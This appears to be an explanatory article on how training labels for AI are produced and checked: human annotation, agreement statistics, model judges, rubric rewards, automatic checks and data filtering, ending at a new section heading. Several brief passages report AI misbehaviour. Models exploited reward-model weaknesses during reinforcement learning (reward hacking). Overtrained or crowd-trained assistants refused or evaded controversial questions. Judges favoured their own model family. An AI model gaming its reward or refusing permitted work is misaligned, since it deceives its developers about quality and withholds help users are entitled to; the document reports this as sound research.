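# Ground-truth labels for AI training: human annotation, model-generated labels and how to verify them

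## What ground-truth labels are and who supplies them

A label is a judgement attached to a data item and used to train or test an AI model. Ground truth is the set of labels that a developer treats as true when training or scoring a model, whether or not they are correct. Much of it began as the opinions of annotators, people paid to look at items and decide how to label them, rather than as measurements.

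People once supplied most of these judgements, but AI models now supply a growing share, known as model labels. Some labels sold as human are copies of a model's answer. Anyone who assembles or approves a dataset therefore has to check where its labels came from as well as whether they are right.

Labels range in size from a single tag to a full text. For a toxicity tag, an annotator reads a comment and marks yes or no. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. For a worked solution, the annotator writes out the steps and result of, say, a mathematics problem, and the whole text is the label because it expresses a judgement about how the problem should be answered. A second reader can check a tag in moments, but checking a worked solution may take as much knowledge as writing it.

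### Where labels enter training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's judgements into a training signal for a language model, uses judgements of all these sizes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next word of internet text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The recipe is now dated, but it shows where each kind of label is used.

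OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are examples of the answers OpenAI wanted. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, and this is the stage at which a worked solution enters training. This first dataset held about 13,000 prompts.

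The contractors then ranked answers that the models had written. For each of about 33,000 prompts they put between four and nine answers in order. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. On these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as the answer's score. For each pair, training tries to make the following quantity small:

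loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

Here x is the prompt, a is the answer the contractor preferred, b is the other answer and r is the score. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that an annotator would prefer a is 50%. If a scores one point higher, the probability is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. The loss is largest when the preferred answer has the lower score, so training changes the scores most on those pairs. As a result, when the reward model already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label shifts the scores more than a correct one would.

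The last stage of training used no new human labels. InstructGPT wrote answers to prompts from a set of about 31,000, and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted InstructGPT to raise those scores, with a penalty for moving far from the model trained on demonstrations. Any mistakes or personal preferences in the contractors' rankings reached InstructGPT through the scores.

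The evaluation also used human labels. Contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 and recorded yes-or-no labels, such as whether it contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. Because these contractors had also produced training labels, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had not, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. So the model had not simply learned the first group's quirks. But the second group came from the same vendors, so the result is weak evidence of what other people would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people".

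The choice of the better answer also depended on the instructions. OpenAI told annotators to prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. During training, annotators could therefore prefer an answer that assisted with a harmful request, then reject the same answer in the final evaluation, without any of them making a mistake. OpenAI also replaced an early tag, "potentially harmful", with narrower ones because the original required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

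### Correctness and human origin

A buyer of labels may want correctness, human origin or both. A label is correct if it is right, whoever produced it. It has human origin if it records a person's own judgement and was not copied from a model. A label can have one property without the other. For example, a tired annotator can supply a human label that is wrong, while an annotator who pastes in a chatbot's answer can supply a correct label that contains no human judgement.

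For a factual question, such as the year a treaty came into force, the buyer needs the correct answer, and it doesn't matter if a model supplied it. The answers to an opinion survey have to come from people. If researchers ask a thousand people whether they would trust a diagnosis made by a machine, the answers are correct only if they reflect what those people think. Even if a model produced exactly the same percentages without anyone being surveyed, they would still be a prediction of what people would say.

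Preference labels are harder to classify because a single choice can combine a question of fact with a question about what users value. Suppose one answer to a question about a medicine is warm and clear but gives the wrong dose, while the other is brusque but correct. A pharmacist or a reference book can settle the dose, but how much the tone matters depends on the people who will use the model.

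*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) says that annotators' judgements can serve as evidence of something that holds independently of the annotator. It puts two projects from 2022 in this category. DeepMind asked annotators whether an answer broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice", and whether a text offers financial advice looks like a matter of fact. Anthropic chose annotators largely for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, without screening them for agreement on which answers were better, and hoped that the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. If labels are evidence, a model that detects the same facts more reliably could replace the annotator. Some developers, however, may want preference labels because they think people's own choices should decide how a model behaves. For them, a model-generated label is no substitute, even when it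 matches what the annotator would have picked. A dataset that records only which answer won doesn't show which purpose the labels serve, so the buyer has to decide this before ordering them.

The correct label is hard to define when careful people disagree. If seven out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, developers commonly take a majority vote, record "toxic" and discard the other three judgements. *Position* (2026), which argues that every ground truth is a human construction, adopts the term "human label variation" for such splits. Some are caused by inattention or a lack of expertise, but others are not mistakes. On subjective questions, annotators may divide along social lines, and *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) argues that a single label then favours whichever group is most numerous among them. A developer can instead train on a target of 0.7 toxic and 0.3 not toxic,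 which existing software supports with a one-line change.

Whether the extra detail is worth keeping depends on how much of the disagreement is noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) statistically analyses a dataset on whether one sentence follows from another. It finds that much of the disagreement came from stable habits of individual annotators and consistent patterns in who agreed with whom, which random slips could not explain. This is a single case study, on a task that leaves room for interpretation. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) makes the broader claim that ground truth is manufactured through choices about whom to recruit, how to frame the task and what to filter out beforehand. That is hard to deny for toxicity tags, but it goes too far for the year of a treaty, since such choices affect which questions annotators see and how often they answer correctly but do not change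 the year itself.

### Measuring agreement

Buyers usually learn how much annotators disagree from a single figure, the percentage of items on which annotators gave the same label. That figure can overstate how reliable the labels are, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two annotators each mark the same 100 comments as safe or unsafe. They agree on 90 of them, and each calls 90 comments safe. If both had labelled at random at those rates, they would both have chosen "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of comments and "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would have agreed on 82%.

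Chance-corrected agreement removes this head start. Its best-known form, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. In the example κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains the fraction as the agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved, divided by the amount that perfect annotators would have achieved. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

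Given the example's totals, both annotators must have called 85 comments safe and 5 unsafe, and disagreed on the other 10. They therefore agreed on only 5 of the 15 comments that at least one of them flagged. The correction matters because a buyer who wants labels to catch unsafe comments would learn little of this from "90% agreement".

Kappa depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, sets out several definitions. In the simplest, each annotator tosses a fair coin, so chance agreement is 50% and the same 100 comments yield a kappa of 0.80. Cohen's version calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label, so kappa is much lower when nearly everything is safe. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 90% for the comments. They were choosing between two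 answers, so their chance agreement was roughly 50%, if neither position on the screen had an advantage. This gives a kappa of about 0.45, which is close to Cohen's kappa for the comments.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. It suits the untidy data that labelling projects tend to produce, since it works with any number of annotators and tolerates items that some of them skipped. On a rating scale it can also count a clash between 1 and 7 as worse than one between 6 and 7. For the 100 comments it comes to about 0.45, close to kappa because both annotators use "safe" equally often. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. These thresholds are conventions, and a sensible minimum depends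 on what a wrong conclusion would cost.

High agreement between annotators is weak evidence that the labels are correct, because annotators who misread the instructions in the same way will agree. It is no evidence that humans produced them, because two annotators who paste every item into the same chatbot could reach a kappa of 1.

### From crowd work to expert vendors

Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that opened in 2005, was for two decades the best-known place to buy human labels. IEEE Spectrum reports that it grew out of an internal Amazon system for distributing tasks that were easy for people but hard for computers. Customers posted small tasks, typically for a few cents each, and anyone Amazon had approved could take them. Kauffman, who once did this work full time, recalls in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that the tasks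 included surveys, data collection, content moderation and AI training. More than 500,000 workers registered, but Amazon has not disclosed how many were still active near the marketplace's end.

Crowd work made very large datasets possible. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled the photographs in ImageNet, which became a standard test for image recognition. But according to *Position*, the documentation of ImageNet's most used version explains too little about its sources, classes and labellers for other researchers to judge whether the ground truth suits their purpose.

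InstructGPT used 40 screened contractors, who had written instructions and a shared chat room for questions, and the market has since moved further toward selected workforces. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the firms that now recruit people to train models, and says the newer firms offer curated workforces and expert annotation. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* gives the likely reason, which is that AI can handle more of the basic tasks and specialised companies increasingly package the human work that remains valuable for training and evaluating models. Once a model can reliably do a task such as tagging photographs, human labels are worth paying for mainly where models still fail or where the buyer specifically wants a person's view. Where models still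 fail, the annotator often needs to know the subject, as a doctor or a programmer would.

The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reported that Amazon stopped admitting new customers to its Mechanical Turk marketplace on 30 July 2026. Amazon also stopped admitting new customers to two related services: SageMaker Ground Truth, which is used to run labelling jobs, and Augmented AI, which is used to have people review a model's output. In August Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would close permanently on 30 September 2026, giving no reason except that the decision came "following an assessment". The Next Web suggests that machines can now do the tasks sold on the marketplace. It also cites Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, who described years of decline as Amazon put fewer resources into the platform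 and workers left for rivals. Both explanations could be true, but Amazon hasn't confirmed either.

SageMaker Ground Truth remains open to existing customers, but new customers have had no access since 30 July. Reports differ on whether it closed along with Mechanical Turk because one sentence in Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) extends the closure to Ground Truth and Augmented AI without qualification. The next sentence limits this to the Mechanical Turk "Worker type", which customers can no longer choose for labelling jobs or human review from 30 September. *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, shows customers selecting that worker type from a menu when they set up a job. AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* lists two other options, a private workforce of the customer's own employees or contractors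 and an outside vendor, and confirms that existing customers can keep using the service.

How long that will last is less certain. Classmethod (2026), in a summary of Amazon's service notices from 30 June, lists Ground Truth among the services that were to stop taking new customers, with no shutdown date. AWS (2026) promised to keep operating and supporting an earlier batch of services with the same status. But Mechanical Turk was on the same June list, also with no end date, and it closed three months later. Customers who must vouch for a dataset labelled on Mechanical Turk will have access to their transaction history only until 28 January 2027.

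## Producing labels with a model or an automatic check

Developers can now use a model or a program to label simple comparisons they once sent to a crowd marketplace. A model can act as a judge, choosing the better of two answers or marking a single answer against written criteria. If a question has a checkable result, a program can mark each answer right or wrong.

One medical question shows how these methods differ. It comes from a training set of about 20,000 medical prompts that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a doctor should give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with severely acidic blood. A standard formula gives a total bicarbonate deficit of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting all of it quickly is dangerous, so the dataset's reference answer is about 150 mEq.

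Suppose a model writes two answers. The first works through the formula using the patient's weight and blood results, calls the condition severe and tells the doctor to give all 780 mEq. The second recommends about 150 mEq as a partial correction and warns against overcorrection, but shows no calculation.

### Making preference pairs with a model judge

To get a preference pair, the developer runs the same prompt twice through the model being trained, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. In this example, the answers are the full-dose one and the cautious one.

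The developer then writes a prompt for the judge. In the Google study *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) built theirs from instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the item with its two answers, and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=". The instructions contained the criteria, which for summaries included coherence, accuracy and coverage. For the bicarbonate question, a developer might tell the judge to put the patient's safety ahead of completeness.

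Lee and colleagues also tried having the judge write out its reasoning before choosing. With basic instructions, this raised its agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. With more detailed instructions, adding eight worked examples lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the developer can read the judge's probabilities for "1" and "2" directly instead of having it write out a verdict. If these are 0.54 and 0.06, with the rest spread over other words, the developer divides each by their sum, 0.60, to get 0.90 for answer 1 and 0.10 for answer 2.

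Some judges favour an answer because of where it appears, so the developer asks again with the order swapped. Suppose a judge gives the cautious answer 0.90 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second. The average, 0.75, is its soft label. A hard label would record only that it won. If a judge always picked whichever answer came first, averaging would give each answer 0.50, correctly showing no preference.

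The reward model then trains on the soft label, p. The loss is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT with a second term added:

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

Here d is the reward model's score for the cautious answer minus its score for the full-dose answer. With a hard label, p = 1 and the second term disappears, so the loss keeps falling as d grows. With p = 0.75, the loss is smallest when d = log(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1, and rises beyond that. A soft label therefore limits how strongly one uncertain verdict can affect the reward model. This helps only if the judge's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when it gives an answer a probability of 0.75, it is right about three times in four.

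### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

Anthropic used this approach in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) to replace human labels for harmlessness. Its crowdworkers had previously rewarded evasive answers, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. Anthropic wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests but explain why.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers had the assistant criticise and rewrite its answers according to written principles, then trained a new model on the rewrites. That model produced pairs of answers, and a judge chose the less harmful one in each pair. For each comparison, the judge received one of 16 principles, picked at random. One principle was to choose the answer that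 a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

People still supplied about 43% of the reward model's labels. They made the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and a model made the 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness.

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, however, the reasoning usually settled on one answer, and the probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers limited these to between 40% and 60%, because models trained on the raw values gave more extreme responses. Some models that were trained too much became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative prompts.

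Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison between human and model labels wasn't fair, though, because the annotators who produced the human labels had instructions that probably favoured evasive answers, while the crowdworkers in the final evaluation were told to prefer answers that gave reasons.

Lee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a term Bai and colleagues had introduced. For each task, they took an existing set of human preference pairs and made a second version in which PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, chose the winners. They trained one reward model on each version, then used each reward model to train a copy of the same small model. Human evaluators compared the results with a baseline that had received no reinforcement learning.

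| What evaluators measured | Trained on model labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Answers rated harmless (baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When evaluators directly compared the model trained on human labels with the one trained on model labels, they chose the latter 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, neither significantly different from an even split. The advantage of training on model labels was statistically significant for harmlessness. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, which explains a good part of their improvement over it, but length hardly affects the comparison between human and model labels.

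The reward models were less evenly matched. On summaries, the one trained on human labels predicted unseen human preferences 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on model labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to its usefulness, which should ultimately be tested by training a model with it and having people evaluate the result. Combining both kinds of label for summaries brought no improvement over human labels alone.

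The study also tested training without a reward model. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Evaluators preferred summaries from this version 60% of the time over those from the usual version with a judge of the same size. A reward model goes out of date as the trained model's answers drift away from the ones the reward model learned from. Using the judge directly avoids this problem, but the developer has to run it on every answer the model writes in training.

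These are strong results for model labels, but the tasks were narrow. Summarising a Reddit post takes little specialist knowledge, and an evaluator can check a summary by reading the post. The bicarbonate question is harder to judge because the full-dose answer looks more thorough to anyone who doesn't know the dose is dangerous.

### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria for an answer, usually with a weight for each. In the most careful projects, experts write the criteria and a model applies them. An expert then has to write the criteria only once per question, however many answers the model grades.

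HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses physicians' criteria to grade answers in medical conversations. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). The criteria cover accuracy and other matters, such as tone. Negative criteria describe things an answer should not contain, and an answer can lose points for meeting them.

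*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to law and finance. For this dataset, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria with weights from −10 to 10. Each criterion had to cover a single point and be clear enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer met it. Independent experts later accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid.

To choose a judge, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three models grade the same answers to 101 tasks. The experts' agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.59, which reflects substantial disagreement even though the criteria were written to prevent it. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, averaging about 0.60, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.54. Agreement between models and experts was also higher than reported for HealthBench,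 as measured by the macro F1 score, which averages accuracy on met and unmet criteria.

Developers also use rubrics as training rewards. In the simplest version that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The bicarbonate question has seven criteria. With the weights used in training, they are:

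- Applying the formula correctly (1.0)
- Recommending about 150 mEq (1.0)
- Explaining why the first correction is only partial (0.7)
- Showing the calculation before giving the reduced dose (0.7)
- Using the patient's data accurately (0.7)
- Noting that the condition is severe and needs caution (0.3)
- Mentioning the risk of overcorrection (0.9)

The weights add up to 5.3. The cautious answer meets the criteria on the dose, the partial correction and the risk, so it scores 2.6 / 5.3, or 0.49. Under a strict reading, the full-dose answer earns credit only for the formula and the patient's data, which gives 1.7 / 5.3, or 0.32.

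A lenient judge could reverse this result. The full-dose answer shows the calculation but doesn't reduce the dose, and it says the condition is severe but doesn't urge caution. If the judge gives credit for half-meeting those two criteria, its score rises to 2.7 / 5.3, or 0.51, and training rewards the dangerous answer more. Akyürek and colleagues' rule of one point per criterion would remove the ambiguity. A developer could also give the safe dose a much larger weight.

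Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results by showing the judge the whole rubric and having it give a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of adding up weights. In one experiment, they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. Training with ratings but no rubric produced a score of 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and a rubric written by physicians raised it to 34.8%. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did about as well, at 35.9%, but those it wrote without reference answers reached only 32.0%.

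The gains may be partly specific to the judge. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in training and also graded the main HealthBench evaluation, so the trained models may have learned whatever features it tends to score highly. Training with rubrics also improved results on a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers, which suggests that the gains don't depend entirely on the judge. But the relative gain over training with plain ratings was at most 7% on that test, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

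Published agreement figures for rubric graders may not show how well the graders match independent human annotators. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that its judge matched human annotators on 89.3% of 664 criteria, with a kappa of 0.76, but the annotators were two of the paper's authors. *SoK* (2026), a review of grading in law, finds that several rubric benchmarks report only how often model judges agree with one another, and that some report no agreement figures. Agreement among models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewording rubrics for clarity without using human labels made judges agree more with one another but no more with humans.

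### Known errors of model judges

Position bias was the best-known bias of early model judges, but it has nearly disappeared in recent general-purpose models. In Lee and colleagues' tests, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position after the two answers were swapped in 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so in 56%. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured how many more verdicts changed after a swap than after repeating the same prompt. Swaps changed an extra 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both older judges, but at most 6 for each of five models from 2026.

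Not every judge is this steady. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. These are far cheaper than ordinary language models, and their output is already a soft label, but all eight had a position bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used older open models and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the answers changed places. They converted these reversals into ties, which left more than half the pairs without a preference. Swapping the order prevents false winners, but it can't show which answer in those pairs is better.

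GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, whereas all five models from 2026 penalised padding strongly enough to reject better answers, even though their instructions told them to ignore length. A developer who wants concise answers may welcome the newer bias, but rewarding brevity to correct for the older bias would make the newer one worse.

Tone still affects judges of both kinds. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42% after a model rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Some of that drop may be justified, since the rewriting could also have made the answers less clear. Judges were also less likely to choose the better answer when it carried an invented citation. They may have been right to distrust a made-up source, but the experiment included no real citations for comparison.

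Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family. A judge that often picks its own family's answers may simply be recognising good ones, so Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. In all four families they tested, judges supported their own family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since judges could predict their own family's text more easily word by word, and allowing for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

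Models can favor their own output even when the criteria are precise. Pombal and colleagues had models judge whether code met requirements that a program could check. When code failed a requirement, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass it by mistake if the code was its own as if it came from an unrelated model. This ratio compares small error rates, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct overall. On HealthBench, where many criteria leave more room for opinion, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. In a separate test on instruction-following, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

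Biases can also distort soft labels without changing the winner. Lukassen and colleagues found that several irrelevant cues, including position and tone, moved a typical decision model's probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing the verdict. Counting only changed verdicts would miss these shifts, but a reward model trained on the probabilities would learn them. Developers can check for them by adding cues such as padding to a sample of answers and comparing the probabilities before and after. Choosing a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the answers also reduces one known source of error.

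### Automatic checks

An automatic check is not biased by an answer's tone or by whether a related model wrote it. In mathematics, a program can compare a final answer with the known one. For code, it can run unit tests, which feed the code chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A proof checker verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Gunjal and colleagues treat an automatic check as a rubric with one criterion, scored 0 or 1.

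When a suitable automatic check exists, it is usually better than a model judge. Pombal and colleagues asked twelve models to verify whether answers followed simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. The models were right 81% to 91% of the time, on a task that a short program can do without error. Their accuracy ranged from 46% to 97% when they judged whether code would pass particular tests.

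For the bicarbonate question, a program could extract the recommended dose and compare it with 150 mEq. It would pass the cautious answer and fail the full-dose answer, regardless of how long or polished they were. But an exact comparison might fail an answer recommending "100 to 150 mEq" even if a doctor would accept it. It would also pass an answer that reached 150 through a wrong formula, though the same reasoning could harm a patient of a different weight.

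Checking final answers in mathematics has the same weakness, since two mistakes can cancel out and produce the right number. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds criteria to penalise faulty steps that a right-or-wrong check would accept. The survey also cites evidence that combining rubric rewards for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed ones works better than using either alone. A proof checker catches faulty steps, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question.

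Unit tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the median of a list. A program that sorts the list and returns a middle item will pass if every test list has an odd number of items. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, it will return 2 or 3 instead of 2.5.

The same thing happens with real software. SWE-bench measures how well models fix problems reported in open-source projects, using the projects' own tests to check each fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that some fixes passed all of the developers' tests and were still wrong. Some problem descriptions were too vague, so models fixed something other than what the developers had meant. Scores were also noticeably higher when evaluators ran only the test files that the developers had changed for the original fix, because those files can miss what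 a new fix breaks elsewhere in the program.

Passing therefore shows only that an output passed these tests, and how reliably it indicates a correct output depends on how thorough the tests are. Many questions allow no useful test. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that training with automatic checks depends on having a verifiable answer. A program can't check two condolence letters against a known answer, for example, so the developer has to use a judge, a rubric or a person.

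### What laboratories say about human labels

In Anthropic's early work, people produced the helpfulness labels and a model produced the harmlessness labels. Bai and colleagues expected that models could eventually produce the helpfulness labels too. They said they wanted to make human supervision more efficient, with a small number of very good human examples, but not to remove it entirely. Anthropic's public explanation of Claude's constitution also describes using AI feedback, guided by written principles, to evaluate a model's outputs during training.

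Lee and colleagues at Google found in their experiments that model labels were as good as human ones on everyday tasks, but they still recommended treating trained human experts as the gold standard for preference labels in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment.

Those two papers date from 2022 and 2023, and practice has changed since then, so a buyer can't infer from them who labelled the data for a model released in 2026. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how model judges spread from replacing human preference labels to evaluating models and, more recently, to supplying rubric-based rewards.

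In such a system, human judgement may enter only indirectly. One model wrote the criteria for Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set, and another applied them. The reference answers came from existing datasets, and Gunjal and colleagues say such answers may come from experts or stronger models. A developer who needs human judgement in the labels therefore has to find out who wrote the criteria and reference answers, as well as who did the grading.

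## Using models to filter data and human labels

A model that filters data decides which items from people or the web stay in the dataset, whereas a model that labels data adds its own judgments to it. A buyer could read every item in a filtered dataset without learning what the model rejected or why.

### Rating web pages

Language models first learn from web text, which has far too many pages for a large model to rate each one at a reasonable cost. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had a large model rate a sample of pages, then trained a small model, called a quality classifier, to copy the ratings.

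The filtering started with FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English web text. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 randomly chosen pages for educational value by adding up points on a scale from 0 to 5. A page earned its first point for providing some basic information on an educational topic, and its third for introducing ideas relevant to a school curriculum. The instructions focused on school-level knowledge so that Llama wouldn't favour research abstracts.

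The classifier learned from 410,000 of these ratings. On the other 50,000, it had an F1 score of 82% for picking out pages rated 3 or higher. F1 falls when a classifier wrongly keeps or drops a page. The test treated Llama's ratings as ground truth, so it measured how well the classifier reproduced them, not whether they were correct.

Penedo and colleagues kept pages that scored at least 3. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a cut-off of 2 retains 5.4 trillion.

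The researchers trained otherwise identical small models on 350 billion tokens from each collection. Filtering raised scores on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. But the filter kept the kind of text that helps with these tests. FineWeb-Edu has proportionally less text about business, law, entertainment and travel, and the model trained on it was worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English.

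The classifier also responds to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 pages to look like Wikipedia articles while keeping the same information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three classifiers, roughly 5% to 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted. Some of the increase may be deserved, because a better-organised page can teach more.

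Part of the problem seems to lie in the original ratings. When students rated 100 pages using the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a newer Llama model's. But the researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be much smaller. Developers still use the method. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the FineWeb-Edu instructions for other languages, adding only a note of the page's language.

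### Keeping the best answers

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. If an automatic check exists, the developer can instead keep only the answers that pass it. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time. The chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, so filtering with a reliable check can produce training data much better than the model's typical answers.

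Reward models are less reliable, and a larger n gives them more chances to make a mistake. If 1% of answers have a flaw that the reward model scores very highly, a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one such answer, and the reward model will probably choose it. Even a good answer can carry over traits of the model that wrote it.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes an early model that learned to follow instructions mostly from filtered model output. Models generated more than 98% of the data for this training. People supplied about 20,000 items, half as demonstrations and half to train a reward model.

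Models wrote most of the prompts and played both sides of three-turn conversations. The reward model scored each conversation, and NVIDIA discarded those below a threshold. For preference pairs, NVIDIA used a known answer or an automatic check where it could. Otherwise, it first used a model judge, keeping a pair only if the judge chose the same answer after NVIDIA swapped the order of the two answers. It later switched to the reward model, which was right on 87% of a set of hard comparisons, compared with 54% for the judge. The 98% figure understates the influence of people, because 10,000 human-labelled items shaped the reward model that selected much of the rest.

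NVIDIA has continued to use human preferences since then. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 human-annotated samples in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 data, votes from a public site where people compare chatbots, and synthetic safety data.

The pipeline in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses different models and filters for different tasks. For chat, the model GLM-5 writes several replies and a reward model selects the best. For code that runs on graphics chips, automatic checks reject programs that don't compile or that give wrong results, and the pipeline keeps the fastest of the rest. NVIDIA found that more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model during reinforcement learning, so it trained a larger reward model.

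The pipeline translated each non-English safety example back into English and dropped it if its similarity to the original was below 0.8. This removed about 10% to 15% of the examples in each language. People then spot-checked the translations with the highest and lowest scores. These checks can confirm that the filter catches obvious failures, but they provide little evidence about translations that scored close to 0.8, where the filter is most likely to be wrong.

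### Finding human labels that look wrong

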